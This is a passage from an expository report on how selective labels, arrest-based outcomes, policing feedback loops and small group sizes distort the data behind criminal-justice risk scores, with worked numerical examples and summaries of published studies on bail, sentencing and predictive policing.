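The hospital studies provide good evidence that a larger dataset can make predictions worse for some groups, even when overall accuracy improves. They also show that the number of people added from a group is a poor predictor of the benefit. These problems aren't specific to medicine, since counties differ in policing, charging and supervision just as hospitals differ in their patients and treatments.

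The effects may differ in size between medicine and sentencing. A hospital knows whether a patient died there, while a court usually knows only whether a defendant was rearrested, so counties can differ in how they record the outcome as well as in how people behave. This could make mixing data riskier in sentencing than in medicine. But a short scale based on age and criminal history may transfer better than a model that uses detailed intensive care measurements.

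Accuracy also means something different when the outcome is rare. At most of the hospitals, 5% to 10% of patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right at least 90% of the time. In Broward County, where about half of the Black defendants were rearrested, predicting no rearrests would be right for only about half of them. A 4-point change in accuracy therefore can't be translated into a number of wrongful high-risk scores.

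None of these studies combined court records from different counties. A state sentencing commission could do this with files it already holds. It would train a model on one county's cases, add the cases from each of the other counties in turn, and measure the errors for every group in the first county. If it tries many counties, it should confirm the best choice on new cases.

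## People and outcomes that sampling cannot reach

Even if a state commission combined every county's files, it would not know what some defendants would have done if released. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether he would have missed court or committed a new offense. The developer has his age, charge and record but no outcome to use as a label, so he drops out of the training data. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The missing people are mostly those whom judges considered dangerous. Collecting more cases could ease an ordinary shortage, but here more cases from the same judges leave out more people like them.

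### How detention hides outcomes

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 defendants, 400 of whom would reoffend if released. Judges release 800 people from group A, of whom 260 reoffend, and 500 from group B, of whom 150 reoffend. The developer can calculate reoffending rates only for the people released, and gets 32.5% for A and 30% for B. Both are below the true rate of 40%, and B looks slightly safer than A even though the true rates are equal. Ten times as many cases from the same judges would shrink B's margin of error from 4 points to 1.3, but both estimates would stay the same.

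Without further assumptions, the true rate could be as low as if no detained person would have reoffended, or as high as if all of them would have:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 800 | 500 |
| Released and reoffended | 260 (32.5%) | 150 (30%) |
| Detained | 200 | 500 |
| Lowest possible rate | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| Highest possible rate | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | 650 of 1,000 (65%) |

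The width of each range equals the share of the group that judges detained, so the developer knows least about the group that judges detained at the highest rate.

Assumptions can narrow the ranges. If judges choose better than chance, detained people are at least as risky as released people, and the lower limits rise to 32.5% for A and 30% for B. If a developer also assumes that detained people are at most twice as risky, the upper limits fall to 39% and 45%. But 140 of the 200 people detained from group A would have reoffended, which is more than twice the rate among those released. A's true rate of 40% is therefore just outside the narrower range, and the developer could not discover this from the released data.

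### Why prison sentences differ from bail

If a defendant is jailed until trial, the developer can never observe what he would have done if released before trial. Most people sentenced to prison are eventually released and can be followed, but their outcomes come years late, and the sentence may have changed those outcomes. A man who enters prison at 22 and leaves at 27 is older, may have lost his job and his home, and may have finished a drug program, so his record after release does not show what he would have done on probation at 22. Kallus and Zhou (2018) note in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that courts can learn about flight risk only from defendants they did not detain, and that the sentence itself affects whether a convicted person reoffends.

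Suppose that 50% of the defendants with a certain record would reoffend on probation, but only 30% would after prison, mainly because they would be older. Judges send 40% of such defendants to prison in group A and 80% in group B. The recorded reoffending rate is then 42% for A (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30%) and 34% for B, although the defendants are identical. If prison instead raised reoffending to 60%, the recorded rates would be 54% and 58%, and B would look more dangerous because judges had sent more of its defendants to prison.

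A model trained on past sentencing records predicts what happens after the sentences judges used to impose. A judge choosing between probation and prison needs a separate prediction for each. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that developers should model the prediction, the decision that follows it and the outcome together, instead of testing only how well the prediction matches past records.

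### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The defendants lenient judges release show what happens to some of the people strict judges would have detained.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used this idea in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) to evaluate tools with a method they call contraction. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 70. The developer takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes the court knows, and removes the 20 with the highest scores, as if the tool had detained them. If the remaining 70 reoffend less often than the strict judge's 70, the tool made better choices than that judge. The method can't test a tool that would release more than 90%, and it provides no outcomes for the 10 people whom even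 the lenient judge detained. A 2018 study by the same researchers found that algorithms could improve on bail judges' decisions in some cases.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, estimated what the misconduct rate would be if judges released every defendant. Suppose three judges release 60%, 70% and 80% of defendants, and 25%, 28% and 31% of those released commit misconduct. The misconduct rate rises 3 points for every 10-point increase in the release rate, so a judge who released everyone would see a rate of about 37%. The economists fitted such lines and curves, separately by race, to data on 268 New York City judges and 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013. The city assigned judges to shifts by a rotating calendar, and the economists found little relation between a judge's leniency and the kind of defendants assigned to that judge.

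They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released, each with a margin of error of about 3 points. Judges detained 30.5% of Black defendants, so without the comparison between judges, the range for that group would have been 30.5 points wide. The estimated difference between the races is 9 points, compared with 6.6 points among the people judges released. As in the imaginary example, the group that judges detained more often looked safer in the data on released defendants than it was.

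Arnold and colleagues then trained a tool on the released defendants, leaving out race, and set it to recommend release for 73% of all defendants, the city's actual rate. It recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Measuring this gap only on released people would have given a figure 1.2 points lower. The missing outcomes therefore hid little of the discrimination in this case, which tempers the theoretical warnings.

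Their estimates also show that the gap was mostly in false negatives. Among defendants who would have committed misconduct, the tool recommended releasing about 65% of white people and 49% of Black people. Among those who would not have, their figures imply that it recommended releasing about 85% and 83%. ProPublica, by contrast, emphasized a gap in wrongful high-risk scores in Broward County.

In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), the same economists used judge assignment to build new bail algorithms that eliminated the measured discrimination. The algorithms also predicted misconduct more accurately, because the method corrected for the missing outcomes. Other researchers are extending the tests of finished tools. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes how Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluate a new system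 with data collected under the decisions it is supposed to improve, and how they demonstrated their methods in a criminal justice setting.

These methods need many judges, a wide spread of leniency and nearly random assignment. Four judges in a county would be too few to fit a reliable line. The methods are even harder to apply to sentencing, because a judge chooses among many sentences and a plea bargain may largely settle the result in advance. No judge gives probation to nearly everyone convicted of murder, so any estimate of how such people would behave on probation would be a guess. A developer could restrict the comparison to offenses such as theft, for which some judges order probation and others order prison.

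*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the usual statistical adjustments often fail where all decision-makers agree, even when the file contains everything they knew. If every judge detains people with a certain record, the developer has no released person with that record to learn from. The paper proposes using the experts' agreement to help fill in the missing outcomes. That may be reasonable for doctors who all recognize the same disease, but judges may agree because they share a prejudice, and the filled-in outcomes would then repeat it.

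### Policy changes and randomized release

When a change in the law leads judges to release more people, researchers can observe outcomes that detention used to prevent them from seeing. Suppose that after a reform, judges release 700 of the next 1,000 people in group B instead of 500, and 245 of them reoffend instead of 150. If the two sets of defendants are alike, 95 of the additional 200 people released reoffend, a rate of 47.5%. The range of possible reoffending rates for the whole group narrows from 15–65% to 24.5–54.5%.

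The calculation is valid only if nothing else changed. If police made a tenth more arrests for the same conduct after the reform, only about 73 of the 95 additional reoffenders would be due to the releases, and the rate among the newly released would be about 36%. Liu and colleagues point out that courts have tended to adopt risk tools alongside other reforms, such as changes in how prosecutors work, so their effects are hard to separate.

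Arnold and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Evan Rose of a probation reform that sharply reduced prison terms for technical violations, which break the rules of probation without being new crimes. The racial gap in imprisonment nearly disappeared, while the gap in reoffending did not grow significantly. This suggests that the violations had been a weaker sign of danger for Black people than for white people. The reform let researchers see the outcomes of people who would once have gone to prison, and those outcomes helped them judge a variable that many tools might use.

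Releasing some people at random would give the cleanest evidence. If a court randomly released 50 of the 500 people whom judges wanted to detain in group B, about 25 of them would reoffend. The developer could then estimate the group's true rate as 40%, give or take about 7 points. Releasing only 50 people would improve the estimate a lot, but about 25 of them would reoffend, and some of their victims would never have agreed to the experiment.

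Randomly detaining people whom a judge would have released is worse than randomly releasing people whom a judge would have detained, because it takes away people's liberty to improve a dataset. A court could limit the experiment to releasing people in borderline cases with no history of violence, but it would still treat people with the same record differently at random, and the range for everyone outside the experiment would not narrow. Comparing judges relies on the existing random assignment of cases, so a court with enough judges should try that first.

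### When a correction leaves the full population worse off

Missing outcomes also affect bias correction, because a developer usually tunes a correction on the same selected data. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the records divide each group into 600 lower-risk people, of whom 20% would reoffend, and 400 higher-risk people, of whom 70% would. In group A, judges release all the lower-risk people and half of the higher-risk people. In group B, they release two-thirds of the lower-risk people and a quarter of the higher-risk people. These choices produce the same totals as before.

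A tool that flags everyone at higher risk would wrongly flag 120 of the 600 non-reoffenders in each group, a false positive rate of 20% for both. But the developer sees only released people:

| False positive rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released people, before correction | 60 of 540 (11.1%) | 30 of 350 (8.6%) |
| Everyone, before correction | 20% | 20% |
| Released people, after correction | 11.1% | 11.1% |
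| Everyone, after correction | 20% | 22.2% |

The tool appears unfair to group A. The developer equalizes the rates by flagging about 3% of the lower-risk people in group B. This adjustment makes a fair tool unfair to the group that judges already treated more harshly, and a test on other released defendants would not reveal the mistake.

Kallus and Zhou call this residual unfairness. They proved that under certain conditions it always harms the group that past decision-makers gave less benefit of the doubt. In the example, judges took more chances on group A, so its released non-reoffenders include more people whose records look risky. In a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the corrected cut-off was too strict for the disadvantaged group wherever the researchers set the other group's cut-off.

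They also tested the idea on records from stop, question and frisk, a New York police program in which officers stopped and searched people on the street. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon and corrected it so that, among people who were stopped, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They estimated that if the model were used on the whole city, it would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of innocent Black people, 15% of innocent Black Hispanic people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people.

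Those estimates should be treated with caution, because nobody searched the people whom police didn't stop. Kallus and Zhou reweighted the stops to match each precinct's population, and assumed that stopped people were otherwise like their neighbors of the same race. That assumption is doubtful, because officers choose whom to stop partly by how people behave. It is still plausible that the distortion is larger than in the bail study, since judges released nearly three-quarters of New York defendants, whereas the police never stopped most of the city's residents. A court can roughly gauge its own risk of distortion from the share of each group that it detains.

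The distortion can also favor the group that judges treated harshly. Suppose judges are strict with group B but release people who make a good impression in court, and the file doesn't record that impression. The people they release are then safer than others in the group with the same records. A tool trained on them would underestimate the risk of later defendants from B with those records. The developer therefore needs to know how judges decided whom to release before predicting which group the missing outcomes will hurt.

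### When decisions shape the next training file

Once a court follows a tool, the tool influences whose outcomes the court sees next. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, study whether decisions stay fair over many such rounds. They prove that equality among accepted people, such as released defendants, does not guarantee equality in the whole population. One common measure compares how often people who would not reoffend are released in each group. Among released people that rate is always 100%, however the court treats everyone else, so the measure cannot show a difference between groups.

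One response is to predict the missing outcomes and fill them in. Valdrighi and colleagues derived how errors in those predictions distort a gap. For a difference in reoffending rates, their formula becomes

measured gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀)

where r is the share of a group that the court detains and e is the average error in the outcomes filled in for them. Suppose a developer assumes that detained people reoffend at the same rate as released people from their group. In the earlier example, the error is −20 points for B, since half of its detained people would reoffend and the developer assumes 30%. For A it is −37.5 points. Multiplying by the detained shares of 0.5 and 0.2 gives −10 and −7.5. The measured gap is therefore −2.5 points, although the true gap is zero. Even if the errors were equal, they would distort B's figure more because more of its outcomes are missing.

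The researchers built a learning algorithm that keeps this distortion small, partly by accepting some people for whom its predictions are uncertain. They tested it in a simulation of release decisions based on the COMPAS data from Broward County. Each simulated defendant has an age and a number of prior offenses, and the only change is that someone who reoffends on release gains a prior. Over time, the average gap in accuracy between Black and white defendants was 0.05 with the new algorithm and 0.09 with one that did not account for fairness.

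This is weak evidence about real courts. An existing fairness algorithm with access to every true outcome had a gap of 0.08, so some of the new algorithm's advantage may come from the simulation's settings. The simulation also rewards release only when the chance of reoffending is below 10%. One algorithm finished every run with exactly its starting score, which suggests that it released almost nobody. Valdrighi and colleagues stress that the setting is simplified, and accept that using a policy to learn from it may not be feasible where decisions have serious consequences.

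If judges in a court that already uses a tool sometimes release people with high scores and record why, developers of the next tool will have outcomes for at least some of those people. If every judge follows the score, developers will have neither those outcomes nor the differences between judges that the New York method relies on.

### Groups too small to sample

For some small groups, the developer already has data on every defendant, so oversampling cannot help. If a county sentences 20 Native American defendants a year and half of them do not reoffend, collecting the 323 non-reoffenders needed to estimate a 30% false positive rate to within 5 percentage points would take 32 years.

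Researchers often respond by combining small groups. In the stop-and-frisk study, Kallus and Zhou put Asian, Pacific Islander and Native American people into an "Other" category. They estimated that the corrected model would wrongly target 16% of innocent people in that category. A combined figure can hide a high error rate in one of the groups. If a tool has a false positive rate of 10% for 900 non-reoffenders from one group and 40% for 100 from another, the combined rate is 13%.

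A developer can estimate a small group's rate as a weighted average of the group's own figure and everyone else's, giving the group's figure more weight as the number of members in the data grows. This makes the estimate more stable but assumes that the group resembles the others, when the developer wanted to find out whether it does. It is better to publish the group's own figure with its wide margin of error and tell judges that nobody has established how well the tool works for members of that group.

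### Rare outcomes such as serious violence

Judges worry most about serious violence, which is also the hardest outcome to predict. Suppose 1% of 10,000 defendants would commit a serious violent crime if released. A tool that correctly flags 80 of those 100 people and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 1,070 people, of whom only 7% would commit such a crime. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.8%. Adding cases is unlikely to lower the rate that much without much better variables.

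Detention makes the shortage worse. If judges detain 2,000 of the 10,000 people, including 60 of the 100 who would commit a violent crime if released, the developer sees only 40 violent crimes. Without assumptions about what the detained people would have done, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 20.4%. The smallest racial group might account for only three or four of those 40 crimes, too few to measure any gap in error rates.

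Developers can get more events by counting all violent arrests, including minor assaults. The tool then predicts a different outcome, and the label should make that clear, because a judge who reads "violence" on a report may imagine a much worse crime than the tool predicts.

### Records from earlier policies

Old records cause a different problem. They include the people and their outcomes, but the conditions that produced those outcomes no longer exist. Suppose a state legalizes a drug, and the rearrest rate among people with a previous conviction for possessing it falls from 45% to 30%, because many of the earlier rearrests were for possessing it again. A tool trained on the old cases now overestimates these people's risk by 15 percentage points. If 40% of group B and 10% of group A have such a conviction, the average overestimate is 6 points for B and 1.5 for A, so the change in the law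 has created an error gap of 4.5 points between the groups. Adding more cases from before the change would only make the developer more confident in the wrong weights.

The same can happen with sentencing policy. A tool that counts past prison terms may treat a term for a technical violation as a sign of danger, even though Rose's study suggests that such violations were less informative for Black people. The reform prevented many new prison terms of this kind but left the old ones on people's records.

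Local checks could catch some of these errors. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that has studied several pretrial tools, reports in *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* that jurisdictions rarely validate their tools locally. It also warns that criminal histories can reflect unequal policing as well as individual risk.

After a major change, a developer should fit the model to newer cases, even if there are fewer of them, and compare the old and new models' errors on defendants sentenced since the change. Meanwhile, the developer can remove variables that the new law has made misleading, such as convictions for conduct that is now legal. Newer records may still contain wrong outcomes, and Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2025), in *COMBO and COMMA*, note that larger samples do not easily overcome such errors.

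## Arrest records as a stand-in for crime

A court that wants to predict crimes but records arrests is training its tool on the wrong outcome, even if it follows every defendant for years. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups commit a new offense, and the police arrest 40% of the offenders in group A and 60% of those in group B. The recorded rates are then 12% for A and 18% for B. The margins of error are about 2 points with 1,000 people in each group and about 0.2 points with 100,000. The larger sample therefore makes the developer almost certain that B is more dangerous, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

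This is label bias. Ceccon and colleagues, who simulated it by changing labels, consider some error of this kind inevitable. It also distorts tests of fairness. If 30% of each group will offend, a perfect tool would flag exactly those people. Checked against arrests, however, 40% of its high scores might appear correct in A and 60% in B. Its false positive rate would then appear to be about 20% in A and 15% in B. Changing the tool's predictions to equalize these figures would introduce real errors.

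Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, tested whether six common fairness measures can reveal label bias. They used data on about 130,000 Americans, each with a score for how likely they were to sign up for a public service. To bias the labels, they counted white people as likely to sign up at a score of 0.3 and Black people only at 0.7. Most of the measures responded clearly to this bias when the two groups had equal true rates. When the true rates were 12% for Black people and 54% for white people, most barely changed, and all six showed a gap even with correct labels. A developer therefore needs outside evidence about how arrests relate to offending.

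### How closely arrests follow offending

Many researchers regard arrest for a violent crime as the fairest outcome available, because police have less discretion over whether to make one. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white. These shares of the incidents led to an arrest:

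| Crime | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Police arrested white offenders at a higher rate for every crime, the opposite of what critics of arrest data usually expect. Much of the difference depends on where the crimes happened. Memphis police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. Nashville police made an arrest in 54% of simple assaults, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them, but these explanations can't be distinguished using the data.

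Such differences matter for a risk tool whatever their cause. If two people each have a 40% chance of committing an assault, the one in Memphis would have about a 10% chance of being arrested for it and the one in Nashville about 22%. Arrest rates also vary by type of crime. Averaged across the states, 29% of rapes and 63% of aggravated assaults led to an arrest, so a tool trained on arrests will underestimate the risk that a sex offender poses.

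Fogliato and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of race by controlling for the weapon, location, victim and other details. White offenders had about 27% higher odds of arrest for robbery and only slightly higher odds for assault, but the size and direction of these estimates changed with the mix of cases. An earlier study by Lantz and Wenger found the same kind of reversal. Crimes by Black offenders were less likely to lead to an arrest overall, but when Black and white people offended together, police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offenders. Because the disparity varies in this way, no single multiplier can turn arrest rates into offending rates.

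National arrest figures look more reassuring. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compared arrests with a government survey in which victims described their attackers. For rape, robbery and aggravated assault, Black people made up 36% of both the offenders and the people arrested. White people made up 44% of the offenders and 39% of those arrested, a difference that could be due to chance. Hispanic people made up 16% of the offenders but 21% of those arrested, though victims do not always know whether an attacker is Hispanic. Matching national shares can still hide differences between cities like Memphis and Nashville, which matter because a court sentences people from one place.

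Drug offenses usually have no victim to call the police, so police records of them depend heavily on where officers look. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used data on Oakland, California, in which one neighborhood had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7. Estimates based on a public health survey put drug use in the first neighborhood at only 1.6 times that in the second. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, cite a study which found that Seattle police concentrated on certain areas and, as a result, arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did.

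The COMPAS data from Broward County mix all these kinds of crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* compares Black and white people in those data who are similar on the other recorded variables, and estimates that their recorded reoffending rates differ by 12% to 19%, depending on the method. The paper treats this gap as a strong sign of bias in arrests, but not as proof. Unmeasured differences could explain part of the gap.

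### Patrols and the records they produce

Some cities use past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then add to the records. Ensign and colleagues modeled this process with an urn of balls in two colors, each representing a neighborhood. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the neighborhood of that color and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same color.

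If crime is equally common in both neighborhoods, the mix of colors settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls, so the police never learn that the neighborhoods are alike. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one neighborhood and 11% of visits to the other, the police eventually send every patrol to the second. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes British work in which such feedback loops began even when the records were completely random.

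Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, since they enter the records regardless of where the officer is. Suppose the rates are 10% and 20%, and reported and discovered crimes count equally. The second neighborhood should get 67% of the patrols, but under Ensign and colleagues' formula it gets 73%. Even this result assumes that residents of both neighborhoods report crime at its true rate.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes from the data in proportion to how often police visit. If 90% of patrols go to one of two neighborhoods, the police keep only 10% of the crimes officers discover there and 90% of those discovered in the other. In simulations with the Oakland data, this brought patrols close to the estimated rates of drug use. The method works only if officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

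Other research suggests that the loop does not always harm the same group. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) modeled Baltimore and found that whether the bias ran against Black or white neighborhoods varied with the algorithm and the crime data. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that a tool trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias. For example, if officers search one group on weaker suspicion, a smaller share of those searches will find a weapon, and a tool trained on the results may rate that group as safer. A tool trained on who was stopped would instead copy the officers' bias.

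Extra patrols affect a sentencing tool's data twice, because they raise both a defendant's count of past arrests and the chance of a new one. The developer should therefore ask the police for patrol records as well as arrest records. Without the patrol records, nobody can tell whether a neighborhood's arrests rose because of more crime or more patrols.

### When an extra variable makes predictions worse

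Adding a variable normally improves a model's predictions or, at worst, leaves them about the same. This also holds if the label contains random errors unrelated to the variables. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that when the errors are systematic, adding a variable can improve the prediction of arrest but worsen the prediction of crime.

Let Y be crime, Y′ arrest, X the variables already in the model and Z the new one. One model predicts Y′ from X alone and the other from X and Z. The theorem states that if, among people with the same X, the fuller model's predictions have no correlation or a negative correlation with Y, the simpler model predicts Y at least as well. To see why, write the average squared error of a prediction Ŷ as

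E[(Ŷ − Y)²] = E[Y²] + E[Ŷ²] − 2E[YŶ]

Adding Z spreads the predictions out around the same averages, which increases the second term. The third term can offset this only if the people who get higher predictions are also more likely to offend. If they are less likely to offend, both changes add to the error. In many models, the developer can use a simpler rule and leave Z out if, among people with the same X, Z is associated with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse.

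Neighborhood is the main example. Take two men with two past arrests each, one from a heavily policed area and one from a lightly policed area:

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrest for each offense | 50% | 20% |
| Offenses behind two arrests | about 4 | about 10 |
| Chance of a new offense | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of a new arrest | 20% | 12% |

The man from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes, because fewer crimes lead to the same record there. He is less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested. A model that includes neighborhood gives him a score of 20% and the other man 12%, which is the wrong order for their risk of reoffending, while a model without it gives both 16%. If the two kinds of defendant are equally common, leaving neighborhood out lowers the average squared error for crime from 0.375 to 0.366 but makes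 arrest predictions worse.

The result depends on neighborhood having little direct effect on behavior. If living in the heavily policed area itself makes people much more likely to offend, neighborhood contains useful information about crime, and the model that includes it can do better.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used records of 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The rearrests in these data were real, but **the offending outcomes were simulated**, because nobody knew which people had committed new crimes. The researchers gave each person a chance of offending equal to

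logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ)

where logit⁻¹ converts the sum to a probability and Z is 1 for an arrest in a heavily policed area and 0 otherwise. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance if Z is 0. If Z is 1 and ρ is −0.5, the chance is 31%.

Both models predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, and one also used the type of area. The model without the area ranked people better by simulated offending when ρ was negative, while the model with it did better when ρ was high enough. The test shows how much the choice of model depends on an assumption about behavior, but it cannot show which value of ρ is true for that county.

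A second test used a synthetic copy of real hospital records, which included a measure closer to the true outcome. The researchers trained models to predict patients' medical costs, then checked how well the models identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. A model with 128 variables on current health found more of these patients, and selected more Black patients, than one with 150 variables that also covered past costs and demographics. This is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice, though the gap between costs and illness may differ from the gap between arrests and crime.

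The theorem implies that including county could make the Pennsylvania commission's scale worse at predicting crime, which is another possible reason, besides county's link with race, for leaving it out. A developer considering such a variable could follow the researchers' advice and measure the true outcome for a small sample, or simulate it under a range of plausible assumptions.

### Other outcomes a tool could predict

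**Victim surveys** include crimes that never reached the police, and victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. But the surveys leave out murder and crimes without a direct victim, such as drug possession. They also don't name offenders, so even a larger survey would add no labeled cases to the training data. Researchers can use them to check arrest rates for whole groups, though the numbers for some groups are small. Beck's data came from 151,055 households, but some of the figures for Native American offenders rest on 10 or fewer cases.

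Self-reports can link an offense to a person's record. They leave out people who refuse to take part and crimes that participants hide, and Fogliato and colleagues note that most such studies cover young people in a few places. The samples are also expensive. A researcher may need about 384 offenders in each group to estimate, within 5 percentage points, the share whom police arrest. If 30% of people offend, that takes about 1,280 honest interviews per group. A sample of that size is feasible for checking a label but is rarely enough to train a tool.

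Self-reports would also show how often people offend, which a yes-or-no label leaves out. Someone who commits 100 crimes a year with a 2% chance of arrest for each has an 87% chance of at least one arrest, compared with 20% for someone who commits a single crime with a 20% chance of arrest. Arrest records are therefore better at identifying very frequent offenders than the low arrest rate per crime suggests.

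Using **convictions** instead of arrests removes some arrests that police made on weak evidence, and Pennsylvania counts a rearrest only if it leads to a conviction. Convictions leave out crimes without an arrest and cases that prosecutors drop, and they also reflect charging decisions and plea bargains. In the example with recorded rates of 12% and 18%, suppose 60% of arrests in both groups end in conviction. The rates fall to 7.2% and 10.8%, so B still looks one and a half times as risky, and the same number of people now yields 40% fewer positive outcomes. Convictions reduce the bias only if courts throw out more of the unjustified arrests in the group that police arrest too readily.

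**Violent crime** is closer to what judges want to prevent, and police have less freedom to ignore it. Counting only arrests for violence excludes drug and property crime, but differences between cities and between types of violence remain. It also leaves fewer arrests to study. About 5.5% of the women in the federal PATTERN study were arrested for a violent offense within three years. Estimating a false negative rate of 30% to within 5 points takes 323 women arrested for violence, which requires a sample of nearly 5,900 women if 5.5% are arrested. Pennsylvania's commission concluded in 2018 that it could not predict violence accurately enough to give judges the scores.

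For most courts, the practical choice is to train the model on convictions or arrests for fairly serious crimes and check those records against a smaller survey. If the survey shows that arrests miss far more crime in one group than in another, a developer may be able to correct for the bias, but only if they know how large it is.

### If offending rates really differ

Even a perfect label might not remove the gap between groups. Some legal scholars compare prediction to a mirror because, if one group does offend more often, accurate and representative data will show the difference and the tool will repeat it. They attribute such differences to poverty, segregation and a lack of opportunity, not to any inborn tendency. On this view, collecting data can remove differences created by policing but not those caused by social conditions.

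In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people, true reoffending rates of 50% and 40% led to false positive rates of 40% and 27%. Removing variables associated with race may shrink the difference in scores, but only by making the tool less accurate. It can also harm the group it is meant to protect, because if police arrest Black people for trivial conduct, three past arrests are weaker evidence about a Black defendant than about a white one, and a model that does not include race cannot adjust for this.

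These scholars argue for predicting a different outcome when the current one has little to do with serious harm. A court has weak grounds for imprisoning someone to prevent another minor drug arrest. But the choice of outcome also determines which groups look risky. In the victim survey, Black people made up 51% of robbery offenders and 22% of rape and sexual assault offenders. A tool that predicted financial crime would probably flag a different population. Legislators should make that choice openly instead of defaulting to whichever records are easiest to obtain.

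They would also change how courts use the scores. If risk comes largely from disadvantage, a court could respond to a high score with drug treatment, housing or job training instead of prison. A defendant wrongly labeled high risk would then receive help they didn't need. But there is little good evidence about which programs prevent serious crime, and court-ordered help can become another condition for a defendant to violate. A judge may also respond to a high score with prison anyway.

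Defenders of accurate scores reply that missed crimes have victims, who often belong to the same group as the offender. In the data that Fogliato and colleagues studied, the offender and victim were of the same race in at least four-fifths of the crimes in most categories. The main exceptions were rapes and robberies by Black offenders, at 63% and 57%.

Lowering the first group's false positive rate from 40% to 27% at the same PPV would spare 67 people a wrongful high score, but the tool would miss another 100 reoffenders. If each of those reoffenders harmed one person and four-fifths of the victims were from the same group, the change would harm 80 of the group's members.

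This is a serious objection to equalizing error rates, but it depends on the assumption that a high score leads to something that prevents crime. Prison prevents some crimes while a person is inside, but it may cause others afterward, and it takes a parent or an income away from families. The objection is strongest for serious violence, where the harm to victims is greatest and national arrest figures match victims' accounts fairly well. It is much weaker for drug offenses, where a tool that accurately predicts arrests may mostly be predicting where the police will be.

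## Correcting the model when the data cannot be fixed

Some courts will need a risk score even though they can't recover the missing outcomes, enlarge the smallest groups in the data or replace biased arrest records. A developer can still correct the model by reweighting the cases before training, constraining the training, recalibrating the finished scores for each group, or giving each group its own cut-off. All four methods require knowing the race of the people in the training or test data. The last two also require knowing the race of the defendant in court, which makes them much harder to defend legally in the United States.

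### Reweighting the cases

Reweighting counts some people more than others so that the training data match the population. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the data. If a group makes up 20% of defendants but only 5% of a file of 1,000 cases, its 50 members each get a weight of 0.20/0.05, or 4, and the other 950 people each get 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. During training, a mistake about a member of the small group counts nearly five times as much as a mistake about anyone else.

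The weighted file has the right proportions but contains less information than 1,000 representative cases. The usual formula for its effective size is

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which here gives 1,000² / (50 × 16 + 950 × 0.709), or about 679. Estimates for the whole population are therefore about as precise as they would be with 679 equally weighted cases. The small group's own estimates still rest on 50 people. If 40% of them reoffend, the margin of error is about 14 points with or without the weights. Collecting 188 more members would bring the group to 20% of the file and cut that margin to about 6 points.

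*Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) points out that weights can correct underrepresentation only if the developer knows which groups are short of cases and by how much. It also warns that common fairness software often deletes incomplete records. In the COMPAS data and two other datasets, the gaps were not random, so deleting those records could change who is represented. The incomplete records also tended to show less disparity between groups than the complete ones. A developer should therefore deal with missing values before calculating weights.

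Reweighting cannot represent people who had no chance of entering the data. If the data cover only people on probation, and judges sent everyone with two violent convictions to prison, there are no records of such people to weight more heavily. Reweighting could still make a group's total look right, but the model's predictions for the group's most serious offenders would be based on people whom judges considered safer.

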